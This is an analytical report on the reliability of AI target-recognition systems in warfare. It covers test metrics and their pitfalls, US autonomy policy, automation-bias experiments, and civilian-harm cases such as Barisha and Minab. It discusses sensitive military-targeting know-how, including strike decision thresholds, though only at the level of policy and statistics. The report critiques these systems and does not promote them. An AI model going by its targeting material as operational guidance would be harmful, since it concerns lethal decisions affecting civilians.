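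Anthropic's contracts excluded fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon wanted that limit removed, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical for defence. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on reliability. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he spoke of a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* that, according to a source close to the company, the models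 behave unpredictably in new situations, which could lead to friendly fire.

Shah reports that before Amodei's refusal, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but did want to use the model "for all lawful purposes". Its technology chief, Emil Michael, came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle. According to The Republic, his reasons were that rivals such as China could build swarms of autonomous drones and that he needed a steady partner. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* adds that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy based on risk. But Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the Pentagon's January memo apparently dropped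 a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement. The organisation also argues that such weapons can't interpret subtle clues to what people intend.

The Pentagon turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says its models will run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, where someone could use them in autonomous lethal weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September.

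Michael's arguments concern speed, rivals and who should set the rules, and they don't rebut the claim that the models are unreliable. Amodei's claim has some credibility because it put a $200 million contract at risk, but it covers frontier AI in general, and his statement gives no error rates for recognising objects. In Euronews' *Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, went further than Amodei and questioned whether such flawed models could succeed in any military setting.

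The US military has already used large language models to identify and rank targets in Iran, according to *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026). Shoker and Dorsey point out that the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover this use. The Pentagon claims that new tools, including an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the figure, which measures time saved rather than accuracy.

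## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

Even software built for targeting can pass tests that predict little about how it will perform on a battlefield. A test score measures performance on one set of images, with its own weather, viewing angles and share of armed people. If any of these differ in use, a score that was accurate for the test images can mislead people who rely on it.

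### From held-out images to field trials

Testing usually starts with images held out from training. The usual summary score for software that both finds and labels objects is mean average precision.

Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision scores for all classes of object. To calculate the score for rifles, testers first check each box that the software has labelled "rifle". A box commonly counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotator's box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Testers then sort the boxes by confidence score, from highest to lowest, and at each correct box they work out the precision, which is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. Suppose the images contain three rifles and the sorted boxes show a rifle, a rifle, a shovel and a rifle. Precision is 1/1 at the first rifle, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third,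 and the mean of these, 0.92, is the average precision for rifles. A rifle that the software never found would have counted as zero.

If the test images had contained no shovel, the same model would have scored 1.00. Averaging across classes can also hide a weak class. Scores of 0.95 for tanks, 0.95 for trucks and 0.50 for rifles give the same mean, 0.80, as three classes at 0.80 each.

Sometimes the test is too strict about where the software draws a box. At 500 metres, a box around a rifle might be 8 pixels long and 2 high. If the software draws it one pixel too low, the drawn box and the correct one share only 8 of the 24 pixels they cover together. The test then records a false positive and a missed rifle, although an operator would see a box on the weapon.

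A field trial replaces stored images with a working sensor and real vehicles and people on a test range. The staff know where everything is, so they don't have to guess the true labels from the pictures. They plan the trial around a list of operating conditions, meaning anything that can change the image, including range, camera angle, weather, season, background, concealment, and the state of the target, such as an open hatch. Networks can reach 99% accuracy on the MSTAR radar images partly because the standard test varies so few of these conditions. Just four distances, four camera angles, four kinds of weather and three degrees of concealment make 192 combinations, and a few days of flying will miss most of them.

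### Frames from the same video

A drone camera filming a man with a shovel records 30 almost identical frames a second. Suppose engineers pool the frames from 100 videos and put a random 80% into training and the rest into testing. For a typical test frame, the chance that neither the frame before it nor the frame after it went into training is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames each have a near copy in the training set, with the correct label. The network can get these right by associating a particular wall and jacket with the label "shovel".

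Splitting video frames at random between training and test sets puts near copies of training frames in the test set, which engineers call data leakage. Suppose a model correctly labels 98% of the frames that have a near copy in training, but only 70% of frames from videos it has never processed. It would score about 97% on the random split, but its accuracy would be 70% for a crew flying over a new village.

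The remedy is to keep each video entirely in training or entirely in testing. Separating whole places, days and people is better still, since two videos of the same man in the same yard also share most of their clues. Random splits are still common. The drone study of acted violence and the ATRNet-STAR radar collection both split individual images at random, so some of their scores are probably too high.

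Repeated testing on the same images leaks information more slowly. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on the same 200 images, and each version is right 90% of the time. Chance alone would typically move each score by about two percentage points either way, and if the versions made independent mistakes, the best would score around 94%. In practice they share many mistakes, so the gain is smaller, but the best score still overstates the model's accuracy. Keeping a separate set of images unused until the final test prevents this, preferably with someone other than the developer holding them.

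### Half the test set, or one person in 200

Suppose engineers have avoided all these problems, and their detector really finds 95% of armed people and wrongly flags 2% of unarmed ones. They measured those rates on 1,000 people, half of them armed. An armed force then uses the detector over a town where 50 people in 10,000 are armed.

| | Test set | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Armed people | 500 | 50 |
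| Unarmed people | 500 | 9,950 |
| Armed and flagged | 475 | 47.5 |
| Unarmed and flagged | 10 | 199 |
| Precision | 98% | 19% |
| Share of all people labelled correctly | 96.5% | 98% |

The detector is exactly as good in the town as it was in the test. Its precision collapses because the base rate, the share of people who are armed, has dropped from one in two to one in 200:

Precision = r·b / [r·b + f·(1 − b)]

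Here r is recall, f is the share of unarmed people wrongly flagged, and b is the base rate. Overall accuracy rises slightly, since almost everyone is unarmed and the detector is usually right about them. A briefer could therefore truthfully call the system "98% accurate" in a town where four out of five of its alarms are false.

To reach 90% precision there, the detector would have to flag only about one unarmed person in 1,900 instead of one in 50. Another option is to count only the people flagged by two detectors. If the second had the same two rates and made fully independent errors, both would flag about 45 armed people and 4 unarmed ones, for a precision of 92%. The next frame of the same video would not be an independent check.

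The example also applies the test's 2% rate to the town, but the real rate there could be much higher if the unarmed people in the test had empty hands and many of those in the town carry tools.

### Three thousand trials without an error

Proving a low error rate takes a surprising amount of testing. If a system wrongly flags a share p of unarmed people, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is

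(1 − p)^n

Testers who want to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p need this chance to be no more than 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, they need about n = 3/p trials, a result called the rule of three. For a rate below one in 1,000, n is about 3,000, and the system must make no errors. If it makes one error, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total, and if it makes two, about 6,300. Showing that the rate is below the one in 1,900 that the town requires would take about 5,700 trials without an error.

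The trials must be independent. A 100-second video of one man with a shovel yields 3,000 frames, but those frames are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

The result also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose testers spread 3,000 error-free trials over the 192 combinations above, or about 16 for each. Sixteen such trials show only that the error rate in that combination is below about 17%. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 in each combination would take 576,000 trials. Engineers can reduce the number by assuming something about how conditions relate, for example that errors rise steadily with distance, so that results at 300 and 500 metres help estimate the rate at 400. They can also add simulated images. Both shortcuts need checking against real footage. Rainey and colleagues' networks, for example, failed on real radar images after training on simulated ones.

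### Error rates inside and outside the tested range

In industries where failures kill people, engineers already work to target failure rates. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compared these targets with the performance of well-known image classifiers. One general safety standard has four levels for equipment that operates only on demand, from one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000. The best classifiers at the time failed on more than one in 100 images, even images of the kind they had trained on, which put them at the lowest level.

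Aviation sets acceptable failure rates per hour, from one failure in 1,000 hours for low-risk software to one in a billion hours for the most critical. In Lohn's examples, weapons targeting falls in the middle and lower levels of criticality and missile launch in the upper levels. To fail only once in 1,000 hours, a classifier that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, would need an accuracy of 0.99999997.

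That figure treats every wrong label as a failure of the whole system, which is too strict for a drone that combines many frames before it reports anything. Lohn acknowledges that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts by adding independent sensors, letting a person intervene or restricting where it operates. The classifiers he discussed are also six years old. But the error rate in his example is about 360,000 times lower than one in 100, a gap that better models alone are unlikely to have closed.

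Lohn then tested five standard networks outside the familiar range. He altered 1,000 photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covered patches, at ten strengths each, and ran the networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the alterations grew stronger. All five networks did worse with many small covered patches, as in falling snow, than with one large patch that hid the same share of the picture. Darkening and brightening affected some networks far more than others, so testing one design can't replace testing another.

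Lohn concludes that "brittle" is the wrong word for such networks, since they are neither highly reliable inside their tested range nor useless just beyond it. This seems to conflict with the sudden drops in performance on the battlefield, such as that of the missile-finding program Major General Simpson described. But Lohn changed one thing at a time in photographs whose subject and background stayed the same, while a new sensor or a new country changes many things at once. Average performance can also decline smoothly while performance on one class of object drops suddenly.

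If accuracy falls gradually, testers can measure the decline and plan around it. Lohn proposes estimating how often a system will meet conditions at various distances from its training data, and how often it fails at each distance. Suppose a system spends 80% of its time in familiar conditions with a 2% error rate, 15% in somewhat unfamiliar ones at 10%, and 5% in very unfamiliar ones at 40%. Its overall error rate is 1.6% + 1.5% + 2.0%, or 5.1%. The rarest conditions produce the most errors, and an ordinary held-out test would omit them.

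### The tree in the car park

Buyers often see a demonstration before they see any test results. Breaking Defense's *Industry Starts Work On Weapons That Can See; Autonomy Comes Next* describes more fully the 2020 video in which software briefly put the same box around a tree and a person. The sensor company FLIR was presenting Skyraider, a quadcopter with an onboard neural network. David Viens, a vice-president, spoke of an algorithm that could tell armed people from unarmed ones and military vehicles from civilian ones.

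One tree isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and a system that shows only boxes lasting a full second might never have marked it. The larger problem is that Viens's claim was about a harder task than finding people. A video can support that claim only if it shows enough people with weapons, and enough people with things that resemble weapons, to rule out luck.

Patrick Biltgen of the contractor Perspecta told Breaking Defense that algorithms tend to learn what things look like under ideal conditions, and asked whether training should favour "the weird stuff" instead. Many algorithms are designed to discard unusual data, according to the article. If engineers clean their test images in the same way, the system scores higher, but the test is less representative of war.

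### A soldier's flash cards

In a 2021 radio interview, General Mike Murray, who led the US Army's modernisation command, compared ATR with the flash cards soldiers use to learn to recognise vehicles. He said that if a gunner had to get, hypothetically, 90% of the cards right to qualify, he couldn't imagine an algorithm with the right training data failing to beat that. A human, he said, would then decide whether the algorithm's label was right before firing. Murray did not claim that any system had reached 90%.

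In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, Jatho and Kroll (2022) argue that the same test score means different things for a person and for a model. A soldier who passes has spent a lifetime looking at objects in rain, at dusk and behind fences, so an instructor can reasonably expect the skill to carry over from the test to the field. A network's score is evidence only about pictures like those in the test. Jatho and Kroll cite research in which networks, unlike people, lost accuracy on new pictures gathered in the same way as the originals. They add that training a network on one kind of distortion, such as noise, doesn't help it with any other.

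The claim that people are "far superior" at dealing with distorted images goes further than its evidence, a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. Lohn cites the same experiment but concludes more cautiously that people beat the networks on most distortions, though not always clearly. People and machines can be compared fairly if both get the same difficult footage and the same time. Murray's comparison fails because flash cards leave out the conditions in which the two are likely to differ.

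Flash cards also don't test Murray's safeguard, the human who checks the label. Jatho and Kroll imagine a system that scores 98% on a test where a trained person scores 88%. They ask whether a gunner under fire would question its label or just pull the trigger. Gunners who rely on the software also get less practice at recognising vehicles themselves. Jatho and Kroll therefore recommend testing the person and the software together. Testers could count how many of the software's wrong labels the gunner corrects and how many of its right ones he overrules.

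### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its latest widely available version (Department of Defense, 2023) requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests before and during operational trials. These must give enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts.

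Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before use. An approved weapon must go through the review again if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings change substantially. Under a strict reading, moving a recognition model from desert to snow could require another review. If a person selects the weapon's targets, it needs the testing but not the senior review.

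The directive sets no maximum rate for recognition errors. It makes the Pentagon's research and engineering chief responsible for setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It applies only to weapons, so software that just labels objects on an analyst's screen appears to fall outside it, even if a strike follows. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text leaves those to separate guidance from the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

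The wider rules for testing weapons also have gaps. In a December 2025 review, GAO, the congressional audit office, made 13 recommendations, including that programmes involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Repeated testing matters especially for ATR because each retraining can introduce new errors.

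In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. Law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, making the update due by 3 September, and suggests it could signal a major change in policy. It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met the deadline. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress now requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it waives the directive, and to explain why.

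Other changes are meant to speed up approval. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to grant interim approval to counter-drone systems when tests suggest low or manageable risk, and to accept test results from other parts of the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to count delay as a risk. This is reasonable when drones are already attacking a base, and these systems target drones, not people. But test results from another service are less useful the more the new site differs from the test conditions.

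*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes revised targeting doctrine from April in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If that changed, a detector with 19% precision would need far stricter testing, because a person might not sort the false alarms from the real ones before the system acted.

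NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to define each application's use clearly and to test its safety and robustness within that use throughout its life, including through national certification. The wording is close to the Pentagon's principle of reliability, and it too leaves others to choose the test conditions and tolerable error rates.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The office oversees standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons, judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met those standards, and sets standards for collecting data once the weapons are in use.

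In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. According to the article, the office had 94 staff before the order, including 82 civilians, whereas GAO counts 126 authorised civilian posts. Unfilled posts may explain the difference.

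GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months because a support contract had stopped.

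A letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) adds figures from GAO's full report. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. It oversaw 15 of roughly 110 projects on a faster route for buying weapons. The members are critics of the cuts, and their letter presents the warning about undocumented shortcomings as GAO's own, although GAO's summary attributes it to the testing office's staff. The members also complain that the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. Those reports were one of the few ways outsiders could learn how a weapon had performed in trials.

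The office also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether lawmakers should put projects on the faster route explicitly under the office's authority. These accounts show that fewer people are now looking for flaws, but none identifies an ATR system that went into use with a flaw the larger office would have caught.

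### Gradual release and the comparison with soldiers

Defenders of ATR can fairly reply that no army tests its soldiers in every situation either. A recruit passes exams, trains on a few ranges and then goes to a country he has never seen. Lohn describes how societies license people for dangerous work such as flying. Pilots must pass tests and build up supervised hours, and they lose their licence if their performance declines. He considers licensing AI this way a promising idea for research, but not ready for use.

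The comparison with soldiers is imperfect partly because drones can run copies of the same model. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 2% chance of mistaking a certain shovel for a rifle, and they err independently, about 20 of them will make the mistake. If 1,000 drones run the same model on the same image, either all of them make the mistake or none does. This also makes testing more worthwhile, because the results of 3,000 trials on one copy apply to every other copy, while an army could not practically test each soldier 3,000 times.

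Gradual release is the established way to deal with problems that tests miss. American weapons normally go to a limited number of units before full deployment, and Breaking Defense expected partly autonomous functions to enter service first and provide data for developing later ones. Project Maven shows that this can work, because the Americans retrained its algorithms after they made errors in Ukraine's snow.

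The people using the software could see those errors, but others are found only if somebody checks for them. In the town of 10,000, analysts can work out the detector's precision by reviewing the about 247 people it flags. To learn how many armed people it misses, they would have to check the unflagged, of whom only about one in 3,900 is armed. If nobody establishes afterwards what a flagged man was carrying, a wrong label may be recorded as correct and end up in the next training set.

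Gradual release therefore depends on someone collecting and checking results after a system enters service. Eisner reports that GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the more than 300 under way. The Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI call for such monitoring, but the unit that helps teach them to staff had filled three of its ten posts by February.

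## When does a recognition error kill someone?

A wrong label causes harm only when a person or a weapon acts on it. Whether acting makes sense depends on how likely the label is to be right and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A score of 0.6 for "rifle" may justify looking again at a man in a field, but it does not justify firing at him.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a drone crew must decide at once whether to strike the man, and p is the probability that he is a real threat. If they strike, there is a chance of 1 − p that they kill a harmless man, a false positive with cost C_FP. If they hold fire, there is a chance of p that a fighter escapes, a false negative with cost C_FN. Striking has the lower expected cost only if

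(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold for acting:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful killing is ten times worse than a missed fighter, a drone should fire only when the probability that its target is a fighter is above 10/11, or about 0.91. At a school, missing a gun may be a hundred times worse than calling the police needlessly, in which case the alarm should go off when the probability of a gun is above 1/101, or about 0.01. A probability of 0.5 is therefore high enough to set off the school's alarm but too low to fire the drone's missile.

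The formula requires a moral and military judgement about how much worse a wrongful killing is than a missed fighter. Someone who thinks it is a hundred times worse would need a probability above 0.99 that the target is a fighter before firing.

Crews can often wait, which changes the calculation. Suppose the harm of missing a fighter is 1, the harm of a wrongful killing is 10, and another look would settle the question at a harm of 0.2. If p is the probability that the man is a fighter, looking again is better than ignoring him when p is above 0.2, and better than striking him when p is below 0.98. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a helicopter crew in Afghanistan who saw two people digging in a road and suspected that they were laying a bomb. The crew did not have to attack immediately, so they moved to another vantage point and saw that the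 diggers were children.

Common test scores don't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. The table compares the two thresholds of the rifle detector from the start of this report, which was run on 100 people with rifles and 900 without. Harm is given as a multiple of the harm done by the less serious mistake.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles found | 90 | 70 |
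| Harmless people flagged | 45 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| F1 score | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Cost if a wrongful killing is 10 times worse than a miss | 460 | 130 |
| Cost if a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm | 1,045 | 3,010 |

Accuracy and F1 barely differ between the two columns, but errors at the lower threshold do three and a half times as much harm in a strike, while those at the higher threshold do almost three times as much in a school. Mean average precision doesn't help in choosing a threshold either, because it summarises the whole ranking of boxes, not performance at a particular threshold.

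The rule also requires calibrated scores. The missile-finding program that Major General Simpson described was right about a quarter of the time while its confidence was 90%. At a true probability of 0.25, striking has an expected loss of 7.5 and holding fire a loss of 0.25. The program's confidence was just below the 0.91 threshold for striking, and a slightly more overconfident program would have cleared it.

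Even a perfectly calibrated score for "rifle" gives only the probability that the object is a rifle, not the probability that the person carrying it is a threat. If the score is 0.95 and half the men who carry rifles in the area are fighters, the probability that this man is a fighter is about 0.48. A better camera or network could raise that to 0.5 at most. Any further increase has to come from something other than recognising the object.

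### In case of doubt, a civilian

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". The United States has not ratified the protocol.

A model that must choose between "combatant" and "civilian" reports whichever scores higher, so a score of 0.51 is enough to label someone a combatant. That isn't enough under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, which requires that a person be presumed a civilian unless the evidence overcomes that presumption.

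The article sets no numerical threshold for doubt. A standard of any doubt at all would be impossible to meet, since no observer is ever completely certain. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment. Under either standard, the person applying the rule has to know that there is doubt, and a display that shows only the top label does not give them that information.

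### From the label to the weapon

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the conflict monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional strike that uses technology armed forces already use. Software flags unusual truck traffic at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a message, which a program translates as "launching soon". Another program gives the phone's registered owner a risk score of seven out of ten, the level at which it classifies people as enemy fighters.

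The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. Commanders quickly sign off and send a surveillance drone. Its software labels some objects as crates and classifies the four people loading them as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the crates probably hold material for attacks and recommends striking before the trucks leave.

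In this story the recognition software may have labelled every object correctly. The crates look suspicious because of the message and the risk score. If the case for a strike depends on the translation, the risk score and the reading of the crates all being right, and each is independently right 80% of the time, the case holds only 51% of the time. An analyst who receives them as three finished findings may be more than 51% confident in the case.

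A fictional strike can't show how common such haste is, but Military Times reports that the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Checking each for half an hour would take 500 hours, the work of about 21 people around the clock. An army can supply that many, so speed alone doesn't make review impossible. Planners also select many fixed targets long before a war. The pressure is greater for moving targets, which may be gone within minutes. The military mainly uses AI for these, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

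In the earlier example of a town with 50 armed people among 10,000, the detector flagged about 47 armed people and 199 unarmed ones. Suppose a human reviewer passes 95% of the correct alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones. That leaves 45 armed people and 20 unarmed, so someone still flagged after the review has a 69% chance of being armed. To raise that to 91%, the reviewer would have to reject almost 98% of the false alerts, using the same blurred pictures that the software misclassified.

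The commander who approves the strike may see only a summary. Karen Gibson, a retired general who was director of intelligence at US Central Command, told a panel that a commander will ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". But that responsibility doesn't help the commander decide beforehand if the summary has left out doubts about the identification.

A correct label can also become wrong before the weapon arrives. Lewis and Ilachinski describe surveillance that follows a real fighter, loses him among other people or vehicles, and then follows a civilian without anyone noticing the swap. Drone operators also tend to zoom in just before they fire, so they miss people who walk into the area. Such undetected arrivals were among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations.

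### Do people obey the label?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. A gunner with this bias may fire because the screen shows the label "rifle", even though the object looks to him like a camera. He may also overlook an armed man because no label appears.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested this for the Australian Army. Eighty-one trainee officers each played a gunner who used a remotely controlled weapon, 500 metres from a checkpoint, to protect soldiers on reconnaissance. The briefing said that civilians in the area also carried weapons and that the gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each 20-second clip, an actor appeared and brought out a rifle or a camera in one series, and a gun or a phone in the other. The researchers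 added correct labels to some clips, wrong labels to others and none to the rest.

The first 54 participants watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they shot. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. The labels still had no significant effect.

Accuracy depended heavily on what the actor was holding. In the clear footage, the researchers' statistical model gives a 94% chance of a correct decision when he wore military clothing and held a rifle, but only 32% when he held the camera, which had an unusual shape. About two in three participants would therefore have shot a man holding a camera, and in the blurred footage four in five would have. A correct label on the screen did not measurably reduce this risk.

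Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees were hesitant to fire. They report that participants in the clear round were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. These figures contradict the model, in which people did much better with rifles than with cameras. They would make sense if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were correct. Combined with the overall success rate of 77.6%, this reading implies that participants were too ready to fire rather than hesitant, shooting about 41% of the people holding a camera or phone and failing to shoot only about 3% of the armed ones.

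The result on labels is only partly reassuring. By design, the software's labels were right only about half the time, and many participants said they stopped trusting it after the first mistake. An analyst whose software is right 19 times out of 20 has far more reason to agree with it, and gets used to agreeing. The clips also showed simple scenes without much urgency. With only 27 people in the blurred round, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and participants in that round more often said the labels had influenced them.

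The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. It stayed high after wrong decisions and was higher in the blurred round than in the clear one, so asking an operator whether he is sure is a weak safeguard. In the Florida school alert, trained reviewers confirmed a false alert that a clarinet was a gun, but nobody can tell whether they deferred to the software or made the same mistake independently.

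### Barisha, Iraq and Somalia

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, whose account of Maven's role draws on Manson's book, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

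The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software still made no recognition error by the usual definition, because it reported a vehicle that was really there. A test would have counted that detection as a success. The fatal mistake was to conclude that the people inside were a threat, but the detection made that mistake possible because the observers had overlooked the vehicle until then.

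Less is known about the part Maven played in the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, during American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said soon afterwards that computer vision had helped identify where there might be threats. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) calls him the first civilian killed in strikes that officials acknowledged as AI-assisted. Moore spoke about the strikes as a group and did not say whether software had labelled anything where al-Rawi died.

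Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, writes that Maven reached the Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars' aggregate figures for the two years on either side of that date.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
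| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths come from a higher number of deaths per strike.

Neither part can be attributed to Maven. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules for strikes there and let lower-ranking officers approve them. The earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Operators there disconnected the software at first, according to Lawfare, so it may have played no part in many of the early strikes.

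Deaths per strike rose, which is evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians but doesn't refute it, because the toll might have been even higher without the software. To find out, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. Other Iranian counts range from 155 to more than 175. Many people suspected that AI was involved, and more than 120 Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped pick the school as a target.

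Later reporting points to old records. The building stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

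Albergotti's sources (former military officials and people familiar with the campaign) blame the human analysts and say AI would probably not have made this error. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite pictures and might have picked out the new walls and the separate entrance. Reviewers normally ask for such a comparison when they notice something odd, but it is unclear whether anyone did. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out a further, optional check on the underlying intelligence.

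The claim about AI is right only for software that receives current pictures. A program that ranks targets from an outdated database repeats the outdated information. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside the Maven platform, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence shows that the school was one of them. An initial military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon had not released a final conclusion when Hudson wrote a commentary on the strike for Foreign Policy in Focus.

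None of the investigations described here traces a death to ATR software that mistook a tool for a weapon or a gesture for an attack. In Barisha the dispute was over inferring a threat from a vehicle, and in Minab it was over an outdated record. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. To confirm one, investigators would need the stored video, the label the software gave, and proof of what the dead person was holding. Armed forces seldom publish even the video.

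### Girls with sickles

People have made this kind of mistake. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA, the American research organisation where Lewis and Ilachinski work. In an area with daily attacks on coalition troops, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. A helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because they thought it was about to attack.

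The place and the recent fighting probably influenced each of these judgements, much as the background of an image influences a recognition model. Where attacks happen every day, it is reasonable to expect a weapon, and people who expect one fill in what they can't see clearly.

In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker for a US charity (Hathaway and Khan, 2024, *“Mistakes” in War*). American personnel had followed his car for hours and believed he was loading explosives. Journalists at The New York Times later found that the containers had held water. Unlike the sniper, the crew had time, a good view and several people watching. But once they suspected the driver, they read an ordinary errand as preparation for an attack.

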